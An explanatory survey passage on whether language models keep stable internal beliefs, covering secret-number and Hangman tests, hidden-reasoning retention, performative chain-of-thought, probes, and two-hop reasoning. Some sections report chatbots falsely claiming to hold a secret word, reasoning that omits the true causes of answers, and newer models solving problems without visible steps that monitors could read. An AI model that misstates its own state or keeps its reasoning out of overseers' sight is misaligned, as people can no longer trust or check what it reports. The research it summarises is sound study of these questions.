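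Even a choice that follows from the text can change, because the text grows with every turn. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of ten numbers or ten named things and told them to pick one in secret. Another model then asked yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had picked, so the answer never appeared in the game. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, to zero where they could, so that the software always took the most likely token.

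GPT-4o still switched items in 43 per cent of turns when the items were numbers and 23 per cent when they were named things. The other models, from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Anthropic, also changed their choice at least once in nearly every game. They seem to have worked out an answer from the whole conversation each time, rather than from the part that stayed the same.

### The number-guessing test

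Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models hold a secret number without asking them to reveal it. They told each model to think of a whole number between 1 and 10, and inserted a scripted reply in which the model said it had. Then they asked about a single number, for example, "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" They ran 200 separate conversations for each of the ten numbers.

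Suppose the model really has a number, x, before the question arrives, and answers honestly. It will then say "yes" to 4 exactly when x is 4, so its rate of "yes" answers to 4 equals the probability that it picked 4. The same holds for the other nine numbers. The model must have picked exactly one of the ten, so the rates have to add up to one:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = P(x = 1) + P(x = 2) + … + P(x = 10) = 1

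This doesn't require the model to pick each number equally often. If it picks 7 in 60 per cent of conversations and 3 in the other 40 per cent, the rates are 0.6 for 7, 0.4 for 3 and zero for the other eight numbers.

| Sum of the "yes" rates | Models |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.05 | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o (May and November 2024 versions), GPT-4.1, o1-mini, o4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-V3 |
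| Well below 1 | o3-mini (0.205), Llama 3.1 70B (0.465), DeepSeek-R1 (0.64) |
| Near 1 | Llama 3.1 8B (0.98), GPT-4o (August 2024 version, 1.085), Llama 3.1 405B (1.195) |

(The paper prints −0.005 for o1-mini, presumably by mistake, since a rate can't be negative.)

Eleven of the 17 models, all from 2024 and 2025, answered "no" almost every time. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models estimated how likely a person's guess was to be right. If a model has no number, "no" is the best answer to each question taken alone, because nine in ten guesses would be wrong. Only the full set of answers shows that the model can't have had a number.

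A model's "yes" rates can add up to about one even if it remembered nothing. If it has a fixed preference for seven, and always says "yes" to seven and "no" to every other number, the sum is exactly one. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to this at a temperature of 0.1. It said "yes" to seven 89.5 per cent of the time, and its rates added up to 0.985. People also tend to choose seven when asked for a number.

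The same version of GPT-4o did much worse with other ranges. Its "yes" rates added up to 2.18 for the numbers 1 to 3, which means it said "yes" to nearly three-quarters of the questions, and to only 0.08 for the numbers 1 to 20. If the model really had a number, the rates would add up to 1 for every range, so its good result for 1 to 10 was probably a coincidence.

The researchers scripted the reply in which the model claimed to have picked a number, so even a reasoning model never had a turn in which to pick one. The test therefore measures how a model behaves when the conversation contains a false claim that it has picked a number, but not how well it would keep to a number it had really picked.

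Huang and colleagues also adapted a magic trick. The model had to think of four numbers in secret, then copy, move and discard them over several scripted turns. At the end, it had to name the one number left and a number it had set aside earlier. If the model follows the steps correctly, the two always match. Without written reasoning, most models got a match less than 6 per cent of the time, and the best, Llama 3.1 405B, got one 26 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, got a match in all 150 attempts. But the trick works for any four numbers, so a model could invent them on the last turn, work through all the steps then, and give answers that look the same as if it had kept four numbers from the start.

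### The yes-no game

In a third test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had to pick an object in secret and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A program tracked which objects still fitted all the answers and ended the game when none did. A player with an object in mind only has to compare it with the elephant, while a player without one has to check every new answer against all the earlier ones.

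GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games. GPT-4o completed 13.5 per cent of its games, and the researchers then tried giving it help.

| Help given to GPT-4o | Games completed without contradiction | Average questions before a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 75 |
| Correct rankings of the objects by size, weight and so on | 3% | 55 |
| The secret object, repeated at every step | 21% | 68 |
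| Both | 27.5% | 88 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is holding an object internally, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Repeating the object at every step removes the need to remember it, yet GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 79 per cent of games. Given the rankings as well, it only had to look up two positions in a list, and still failed 72.5 per cent of the time.

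A long game also exaggerates small differences in reliability. If an error is equally likely at every question and always ends the game, a model that completes 27.5 per cent of games makes about one error in 195 answers, and a model that completes 13.5 per cent makes about one in 125. On this rough estimate, supplying both the object and the rankings removed only about a third of GPT-4o's errors.

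### Hangman with and without a private note

In the word game Hangman, a host picks a secret word and shows the player where each correctly guessed letter belongs. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from November 2025 in which three chatbots played the host. Google's Gemini 3, which shows a summary of its reasoning, chose "GALAXY" and drew six blanks. When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the next summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered no. ChatGPT (running GPT-5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also claimed to have a word and answered the question about A. When the user asked directly, all three admitted that the word was not written down anywhere.

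The main experiment used four open models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3. After four turns, the researchers made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was one particular candidate out of five, such as "planet". The candidates included the revealed word, and all were meant to fit the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed word, rejected the other four, and had not given the word away earlier.

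The researchers also ran a diagnosis game, in which the model secretly picked an illness and answered a trainee doctor's questions about symptoms. They played 50 games for each combination of model, game and type of memory. In some games, the model received only the public conversation, with its reasoning deleted after each turn. In others, it also received all its earlier reasoning. In a third set, it received a short private note. After each reply, a separate call to the model rewrote the note using the conversation and that turn's reasoning, and the software added the note to the next prompt without showing it to the player.

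The table shows how often each model passed.

| Model | Hangman: public text only | Hangman: all reasoning kept | Hangman: private note | Diagnosis: public text only | Diagnosis: all reasoning kept | Diagnosis: private note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% | 2% | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% | 26% | 54% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
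| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% | 14% | 82% | 56% |

In Hangman, the note, usually under 100 tokens long, worked about as well as keeping all the reasoning and used roughly a tenth as much text. Results also depended on how the software managed the note. Left to decide when to rewrite it, the models passed between 12 and 78 per cent of games.

Four existing memory systems did little better than no memory at all in Hangman, where models using them passed at most 14 per cent of games. The systems stored and retrieved the conversation between the player and the model. Mem0, for example, recorded that the player wanted to guess the letter "h", but it had no record of a secret word because the conversation never contained one.

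The diagnosis results were weaker and less consistent. Qwen3 32B passed only 18 per cent of games with the note and 16 per cent with all its reasoning, so missing memory can't have been its main problem. Baldelli and colleagues report that it often revealed the illness during the conversation, which counted as a failure. They suspect its training to be open and helpful conflicted with the instruction to keep the illness secret.

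### What the Hangman theorem proves

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no chatbot can play such games properly if it sees only the public conversation. Let H be the conversation so far and x the player's new message. A public-only agent draws its reply from a set of probabilities that depends on H and x and nothing else. If the secret is s, the rules allow only one correct reply, R(s, H, x). The theorem concerns two requirements:

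- Hidden-state consistency: there is one fixed secret s for which every reply equals R(s, H, x).
- Public underdetermination: until the rules of the game settle the secret, H still fits at least two possible secrets.

The theorem states that no public-only agent can guarantee both. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "planet" and "puzzle", and the player asks whether the word contains an A. The agent must say yes if the secret is "planet" and no if it is "puzzle". But H and x are the same in both cases, so the agent's probability of saying yes is also the same, and it can't be certain to answer correctly in both. An agent that chooses at random will sometimes give the wrong reply.

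The theorem as stated seems to have a counterexample: an agent whose secret word is always "planet". Every reply it gives is correct for "planet", so it meets the first requirement. Early in the game, the conversation also fits "puzzle" and many other words, so it meets the second. It does this without any private memory. The proof goes wrong in the step about what the agent must do if the secret is "puzzle", because this agent's secret is never "puzzle".

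The argument works if the same public text could accompany either secret, as when the agent draws its word at random or someone else assigns it. The theorem therefore needs the added condition that the public text doesn't determine the secret. With that condition, it proves that a public-only agent can't keep a secret chosen independently of the conversation.

An agent that always used "planet" would be a dull opponent, but other fixed rules would make a better game. For example, the agent could derive its word from the exact wording of the player's first message. It could then derive the same word again on every turn. Different first messages would give different words, so a player who didn't know the rule would find the word hard to predict.

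The models in the experiment strongly preferred certain words, and a rule of this kind could have used those preferences. When they revealed their words, GPT-OSS 120B favoured "planet", GPT-OSS 20B "python", Qwen3 32B "elephant" and Qwen3 235B "apple". Yet with only the public text, they passed no more than 12 per cent of Hangman games. The corrected theorem doesn't rule out a higher score, so the low score also reflects how the models use the text they have.

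### Products that keep hidden reasoning

The theorem assumes that an agent sees only the public conversation. This was true of many chatbots in 2025, because their software deleted hidden reasoning after each turn. In June 2026, OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, which used GPT-5.5 as its main example, still described a conversation in which messages and replies carried over but reasoning did not.

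That has since changed. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* explains that GPT-5.6 models use the available reasoning from all turns by default, while earlier models default to the current turn. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists the same feature for GPT-6. Anthropic keeps reasoning from all earlier turns by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. Fireworks AI, which hosts models for developers, offers a similar setting.

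Older Claude models, including the Sonnet 4.5 that played Hangman, keep only the reasoning from the current turn. A turn lasts until the model finishes its reply, so if the model searches the web and runs several programs first, its reasoning stays available throughout.

These are settings for developers, and the companies' own apps may work differently. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* says only that Claude.ai and Claude Code handle the reasoning for their users.

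Reasoning kept from earlier turns can still become unavailable. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* explains that some Claude models can't read each other's reasoning. If a Hangman game moved from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 for one turn, Opus couldn't see a secret word recorded in Fable's reasoning. Fable could read it again when the game moved back. A model may also decide that a request is too simple to need reasoning, which leaves none to keep.

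Users can't inspect this record. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning and shows developers a summary at most, partly to stop other companies from using it to train competing models. So a secret word in Claude's hidden reasoning can last from turn to turn, but the player can't read it. (Whether such reasoning accurately shows what a model believes is a separate question.)

ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI added in February 2024, lets it recall facts about the user, and the user's preferences, from earlier conversations. Huang and colleagues report that xAI, Anthropic and Google had added similar features by mid-2025. Such a feature could help a chatbot remember that someone likes Hangman, but it would preserve the secret word only if the software saved the word to memory.

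### Architecture, interface and training

One failure comes from the architecture, because a transformer can't carry over a random choice that left no trace in any text it receives later. Huang and colleagues propose testing recurrent networks, which pass an internal state from each token to the next, as an alternative. But standard recurrent networks also compute that state deterministically from the text, so restarting one from the same text would give the same state. Keeping an unwritten random choice would require adding randomness inside the network and saving the result.

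Gemini's switch from "GALAXY" to "JUNGLE" looks like a fault of the chat interface. The model had picked a word and written it in its hidden reasoning, which the software apparently didn't pass to the next turn. Keeping that reasoning should prevent this kind of failure. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these tests on models from late 2026, so the best guide is how the four open models did when they kept all their reasoning. They passed between 82 and 98 per cent of Hangman games but only 16 to 82 per cent of diagnosis games, which suggests that newer products will do much better without becoming fully reliable.

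Training probably explains why chatbots claim to have a secret word when they don't. A chatbot that had only the public text could decline to host the game, or suggest one that doesn't need a secret. Baldelli and colleagues cite work arguing that training rewards models for bluffing rather than admitting they don't know.

Training can also make choices steadier. Luo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 14B no private memory, but trained it to keep its probabilities for the ten numbers close to those it gave when they first asked about its choice. The share of turns in which it switched numbers fell from 37 to 14 per cent. It still switched at least once in 95 per cent of games, and by the paper's measure its answers still contradicted one another in every game.

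## How far written reasoning shows what a model believes

A model's written reasoning mostly consists of steps towards an answer, and rarely contains a secret word. These steps are the closest thing a standard language model has to an explicit working state, because each one is text that the model reads before it writes the next. Whether they also show what the model believes depends on how much the answer relies on them.

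### What writing adds to the computation

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations in a row before it produces a token. Attention lets the model use what it computed at earlier positions, but each layer can draw only on results from the layers below it. A result that first appears in the last layer can reach the first layer only as a token.

A small model asked to multiply 17 by 24 and add 59 may run out of layers before it reaches the answer. If it first writes "17 × 24 = 408", 408 enters the first layer as ordinary input, and the model can use all its layers for the addition.

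Models can keep track of more than arithmetic this way. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes an example from ARC Prize, which tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games. While playing one game, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recorded the level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms in a line that began "L8: hub q2". A reader who works out the abbreviations can pick out each item.

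### Why the steps may not explain the answer

The written reasoning is only one route by which the question can affect the answer. The activations from the question stay available throughout, so a model can settle on an answer before it writes anything. Suppose a user says they think the shop opens at ten, and this makes the model more likely to answer "ten". The model might still cite only the shop's website in its reasoning.

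Training does little to prevent this. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning Theater* that developers mostly reward reasoning models for the final answer. The paper compares the results with the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. Staying relevant and avoiding falsehoods usually help a model reach the right answer, so its reasoning is usually on topic and not blatantly false. But training doesn't reward a model for being brief, or for stating an answer as soon as it has one.

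Boppana and colleagues cite studies by Turpin, Lanham and others in which models' reasoning omitted the true causes of their decisions, but also one by Mayne and others, which found that models' self-explanations help predict their behaviour. Safety researchers rely on written reasoning mainly to detect misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, consider it useful for this but imperfect and possibly fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer reasoning typically reveals more. Reasoning can be good enough to detect misbehaviour and still leave out much of what a model believes.

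Developers could also reward the reasoning itself. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes training that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, meaning how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. This training made the reasoning more consistent with the output. It also made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose reasoning had not been degraded beforehand. But reasoning can predict an answer without explaining it. If the model in the shop example wrote "the website says ten" whenever the user's remark had swayed it, its reasoning would predict the answer perfectly and still give the wrong cause.

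### Three ways to find when a model has settled

Boppana and colleagues tested whether models engage in performative reasoning, their term for continuing to write as though undecided after settling on an answer. They tested two large open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (the May version) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps to answer.

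They cut each piece of reasoning off at many points and tried to predict the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, in three ways:

- **Probe:** a small classifier read the model's activations up to that point and gave a probability for each option.
- **Forced answer:** the researchers ended the reasoning there and made the model choose a letter immediately.
- **Reader:** another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option that the first model was heading for. It had instructions not to solve the question itself, and to answer "N/A" if the text showed no clear preference.

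On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. On the hard questions, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

The researchers measured this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. The difference between the two rates is large if the probe is accurate from the start and only the reader improves, and close to zero if both improve at about the same rate.

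| Model and questions | Difference between probe and reader | Difference between forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easy recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, easy recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, hard science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These figures compare rates of improvement, so 0.417 does not mean the probe was 41.7 percentage points more accurate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference nearly disappeared on hard questions, where its text revealed an answer at about the same rate as its activations did. For GPT-OSS, the difference fell by only about half, so even on hard questions its text and activations often did not match.

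The researchers trained the probe on the easy questions and applied it unchanged to the hard ones, where its accuracy fell to 68 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 51 per cent for GPT-OSS. A less accurate probe could make a model seem undecided. But forced answering, which needs no training, showed the same pattern, so the probe's lower accuracy can't explain the whole contrast.

A question's difficulty also depends on the model. In smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the probe predicted answers to the easy questions less accurately at the start of the reasoning. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, its accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. Written steps seem to contribute less to the answer when the model already knows more about the question.

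### Performance or checking

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B was above 90 per cent from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence did not change. Boppana and colleagues call this likely performative.

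A model might also keep writing after it has settled on a likely answer in order to check it. Their second example asked for the output of a line of code in Python 3. The probe's confidence in option B, which was the right answer for Python 2, rose to 90 per cent. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. If the model had stopped when the probe first showed high confidence, it would have given the wrong answer.

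On average, though, the extra text made little difference. On easy questions, the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95 per cent confidence and took the probe's prediction as the answer. This kept 97 per cent of the model's original accuracy with 68 per cent fewer tokens. On hard questions, an 80 per cent threshold kept the same share of accuracy with half the tokens.

So the text was often a poor guide to when the model reached its answer. The experiment did not test whether the text gave false reasons, which would be a broader failure. A forced answer also shows only that the model can answer at that point, since it may work the answer out when asked rather than already hold it.

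### Where the answer is held

An ordinary probe, which reads the activations at one position, predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer to easy questions 31.85 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance (about 28 per cent). A probe that pooled activations from all the positions so far reached 87.98 per cent.

The pooling probe first learns how much attention to give each position. In outline, it computes

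aᵢ = e^(q·hᵢ) / (e^(q·h₁) + e^(q·h₂) + … + e^(q·hₙ))

pooled activations = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Here hᵢ is the list of activations at position i, and q is a list of numbers that the probe learns in training. Positions whose activations resemble q get more weight, and the weights add up to one. The probe then turns the pooled activations into a probability for each option. If the model settles on option B at one token and the next hundred tokens are about option C, the probe can still give most of the weight to that one token.

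The model evidently keeps information about its current answer at particular tokens, not in a fixed form at every token. These tokens differ from one piece of reasoning to the next, but the model's attention can retrieve the information from them. In Doyle's program, by contrast, someone who wants to know whether the shop opens at nine always looks at the same node.

To check that the pooling probe wasn't solving the questions itself, the researchers trained another probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. This is a weak check, because no probe could predict random labels on new questions better than chance. The success of forced answering is better evidence, because the model itself produces the answer. The researchers didn't test whether changing the activations that the probe read would change the model's answer, so the experiment doesn't meet Herrmann and Levinstein's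 criterion of use.

### Visible changes of mind

Reasoning models often write things like "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". Boppana and colleagues found that models changed course less often when they seemed sure of their answer all along, which suggests that these phrases are not only for show. DeepSeek-R1 visibly changed course in 2.0 per cent of steps on the easy questions where the probe was at least 90 per cent confident in the model's answer from start to finish (215 of 522), compared with 4.5 per cent on the rest. For GPT-OSS the figures were 5.3 and 9.6 per cent.

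Visible changes of mind are therefore associated with real uncertainty, but less closely than the paper's abstract suggests. They were about half as common in responses where confidence stayed high as in responses with large shifts in belief, although the abstract describes them as occurring "almost exclusively" in the latter.

Reconsiderations also didn't consistently follow changes in the probe's confidence. On easy questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in confidence as it did otherwise, but this pattern didn't appear on hard questions. The results also changed substantially when the researchers varied the number of steps or the size of the shift. A "Wait" is some evidence that a model was unsure about the question, but poor evidence that its belief changed at that moment.

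### Solving problems without written steps

Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story about the institute's findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take those students about six minutes.

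This ability tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text, as OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports. The study measures pretraining by perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average of −log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity reason better without written steps.

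DeepSeek-R1 apparently needed to write out its steps to answer graduate-level science questions. A newer model may be able to answer many of the same questions without doing so, so on these questions too, its activations could encode the answer before its text states it. Such a model may still write accurate steps, but its answer no longer has to depend on them.

### Reasoning in vectors

Some designs would let a model reason at length without turning the intermediate results into words. One feeds the last layer's activations at one position straight back into the first layer, without choosing a token in between. Another, the looped transformer, sends the activations through the same layers several times before choosing each token.

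A vector can hold far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ is about 131,000. A vector of 5,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each has room for 80,000 bits, although a model would not use all of them. The vector could represent several possible answers at once, each with its own strength, while a sentence usually commits to one. In that respect, the vector could be a richer epistemic state than written reasoning.

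Reasoning in vectors would also be much harder to inspect. Anyone can read "17 × 24 = 408", spot a mistake, correct it and see whether the answer changes. To do the same with vectors, researchers would need a probe to read the intermediate result and a reliable way to change it. The pooling probe shows that reading is sometimes possible, but Boppana and colleagues knew in advance that the answer was A, B, C or D, and open questions have no such list of possible answers.

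This became a public dispute when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique in GPT-6 Astra, reportedly looping, made the model reveal less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese article on the dispute. If so, Astra can do at most about twice as many consecutive operations between tokens as GPT-4, and longer chains of reasoning still have to pass through text.

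Astra's written reasoning contains less evidence of the model's misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, according to OpenAI's system card, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, doubts that looping made the reasoning shorter. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), Raschka argues that stronger models make fewer mistakes, backtrack less and so need less written reasoning. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna used 80 per cent more tokens than its sibling Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody called Sol harder to interpret for that reason. OpenAI's study of pretraining is compatible with either explanation, because it found that lower perplexity and some changes of architecture both improve reasoning without written steps.

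## How the form of a model's knowledge affects its reasoning

When someone withdraws the website as a source, Doyle's program also withdraws Ana's starting time, because it records which beliefs depend on which. A program with an explicit store can also easily add a supposition to a copy of its knowledge base and delete the copy afterwards, use the result of one lookup to make the next, or report that it has no entry. A language model has to do all of this with its weights and the text it receives.

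### Withdrawing a conclusion

A chatbot that tells a user Ana starts at nine, based on a website, keeps no link between that conclusion and the website. If the user then says the website is out of date, the model has to work out again what follows from the conversation, which still contains its earlier answer.

In an early test, reported in *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) gave about 30 models two premises, such as that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. These imply that she will study late in the library. They then added a third premise. When it was that she will study late there if the library stays open, the expected answer changed to "she may or may not", because a closed library would stop her. When it gave her another reason to study, such as textbooks to read, the models were expected to keep the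 original conclusion. The best models scored only about 50 per cent when their accuracy on the two kinds of case was averaged. Models that were better at changing their answers were usually worse at keeping them.

This was a very poor result, since a model that never changed its answer would also score 50 per cent. But the expected answers are debatable. Models were asked what *necessarily* followed, and in strict logic the first two premises still imply that she will study late, whatever information is added. The expected answers came from a vote among human annotators, so a model could lose marks for applying strict logic.

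*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) avoided this problem by using a program to work out the correct answers from explicit rules about exceptions. It also used invented words so that models couldn't rely on remembered facts. After each message in a problem, the model had to answer whether a conclusion held. Some problems were about default rules. For example, the model might read that Atools are normally heavy and that a certain object is an Atool, and then, in a later message, that the object is an exception. In these problems, the model also had to answer whether each message strengthened or weakened the conclusion. Other problems concerned properties that members of a class inherit unless something blocks them.

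The table shows how much more accurate models were when a message supported a conclusion they had accepted than when it defeated one.

| Model | Gap on default rules (percentage points) | Gap on inherited properties (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B without written reasoning | 67 | 30 |
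| Qwen3-32B with written reasoning | 1 | 7 |

GPT-5.1 answered correctly in only 3.5 per cent of the cases where a message defeated a default conclusion. It wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1 per cent of irrelevant messages, compared with 36 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, so its errors weren't simply due to confusion by new messages. Written reasoning almost eliminated the gap for Qwen3-32B, which suggests that a model can make up for the missing record by working through the premises again. This doesn't always happen, since GPT-5-mini also reasoned before answering and still showed the gap.

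GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4 per cent of the defeating messages as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right answer about the conclusion in only 20.3 per cent of the same cases. This mismatch can't occur in Doyle's program, which drops any conclusion that loses its last reason. Sadhu and colleagues describe GPT-5-mini's result as knowing without outputting, but another of their results makes that less clear. When they asked about the message's effect before asking about the conclusion, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on the labels fell from 97.0 to 26.4 per cent, and three of the other four models they tested this way also did much worse. These models apparently worked out the label partly by answering the question about the conclusion, so the label probably wasn't knowledge they already had.

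### Reasoning from a supposition

A model's lack of lasting memory is an advantage when it reasons from a supposition. If a user says "suppose the shop opens at ten", the weights stay the same, so the supposition disappears when the conversation ends. The falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues put in a prompt behaved much like suppositions, because models used them in other tasks but often dropped them when challenged. But within a conversation, only the text marks where a supposition stops applying. In the study by Dies, Maynard and colleagues, a list of statements about invented things was enough to make models reject real facts about cities.

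In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested how far models can reason from stipulated facts without writing anything down. They took chains of real facts, such as a film's director and that director's year of birth, and gave every person and thing an invented name. The prompt also contained 16 similar chains as decoys. Large open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Nvidia (Nemotron) combined two facts correctly every time and three at least 94 per cent of the time. With six facts, they were correct 4 to 29 per cent of the time.

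When the prompt used the real names, accuracy on six facts rose to between 36 and 71 per cent. An inference engine would give the same results with either set of names, because it uses only the relations between them. The models evidently drew on what they already knew as well as on the premises, so their reasoning isn't fully separate from their knowledge. That knowledge helps them when the premises are true, but it can't help in the same way when they reason from a supposition that contradicts the facts.

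### Combining two remembered facts

Suppose someone asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. A database can look up the age and then use it to look up the element, regardless of how the two records are stored. A transformer that answers without first writing "86" has to retrieve that number in a layer early enough for later layers to use it to retrieve radon.

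*Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University studied where models fail on two-step questions. When asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", models readily identified Stevie Wonder, but often too late to look up his mother. Extra layers helped less than expected, because larger models tended to use the first half of their layers for a single fact.

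Models may have seen the answers to some questions about real facts in training, so Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", along with 450 worked examples of how to combine such facts. The models recalled the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately.

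The models could combine two invented facts when both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with one from ordinary training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. So the models could do two-step reasoning, but their success depended on how they had learned the facts.

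The order of the layers explains only part of why models fail to combine two facts they know. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to learn the first fact of each pair in its lower layers and the second in higher ones, and it still couldn't combine them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer transformer on made-up symbols and found a better explanation. When the model answered a question about one fact, its lower layers found the answer and its upper layers only converted it into a word. The upper layers therefore learned to look up a fact from an intermediate result only if that fact had served as the second step in a training example.

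Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers, presenting single facts as activations instead of words. This substantially improved the model's answers to the two-step questions it had failed, even though the training contained no two-step examples. A looped design also worked, because its second pass through the layers can use facts that the model stored for the first. These results show most clearly that the form of storage matters, because the model already had the right facts and making them available in another form was enough to improve its reasoning.

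Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) reached a compatible conclusion in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* by measuring how much transformers of different sizes could learn. The models seemed to need to learn each fact twice to answer two-step questions immediately, but only once if they wrote out the steps. The researchers used probes to look for the second copy but found no evidence of it.

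A model can learn to combine facts about some people without learning to do so for others. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained GPT-2-sized models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Without further help, the models correctly answered about 97 per cent of one-step questions and 1 per cent of two-step questions. Adding text that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy on new two-step questions about them to as much as 76 per cent, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at about 1 per cent. As with the reversal curse, how a model can use a fact depends on the kinds of text in which the fact appeared during training.

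Changing a model's design may help, but ordinary training can undo the benefit. Zhang and Chen (*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, 2026) built looped transformers that pass the result of the first step to the second loop as though it were a word. Two of their three versions answered new two-step questions almost perfectly when training rewarded only the answer. When they were trained to predict every word, as real language models are, their accuracy rose and then declined, though they could still recall both facts needed for the answer.

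These models are small, and larger ones do better. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that transformers began to answer two-step questions about birth years correctly only with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training, and even then got about half right. The large models that Detkov and colleagues tested correctly answered between 37 and 64 per cent of two-step questions from memory, compared with 100 per cent when the facts were in the prompt. Every question used facts the model had shown it could recall. On questions that needed four or more facts, accuracy from memory was at most 12 per cent.

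Having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough either. When Detkov and colleagues gave the same three models a list of connections among 50 to 60 points, the models could name a neighbour of a given point at least 99 per cent of the time, but could name a point two connections away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. The connections were all explicit, but the models still had to search them without writing anything down.

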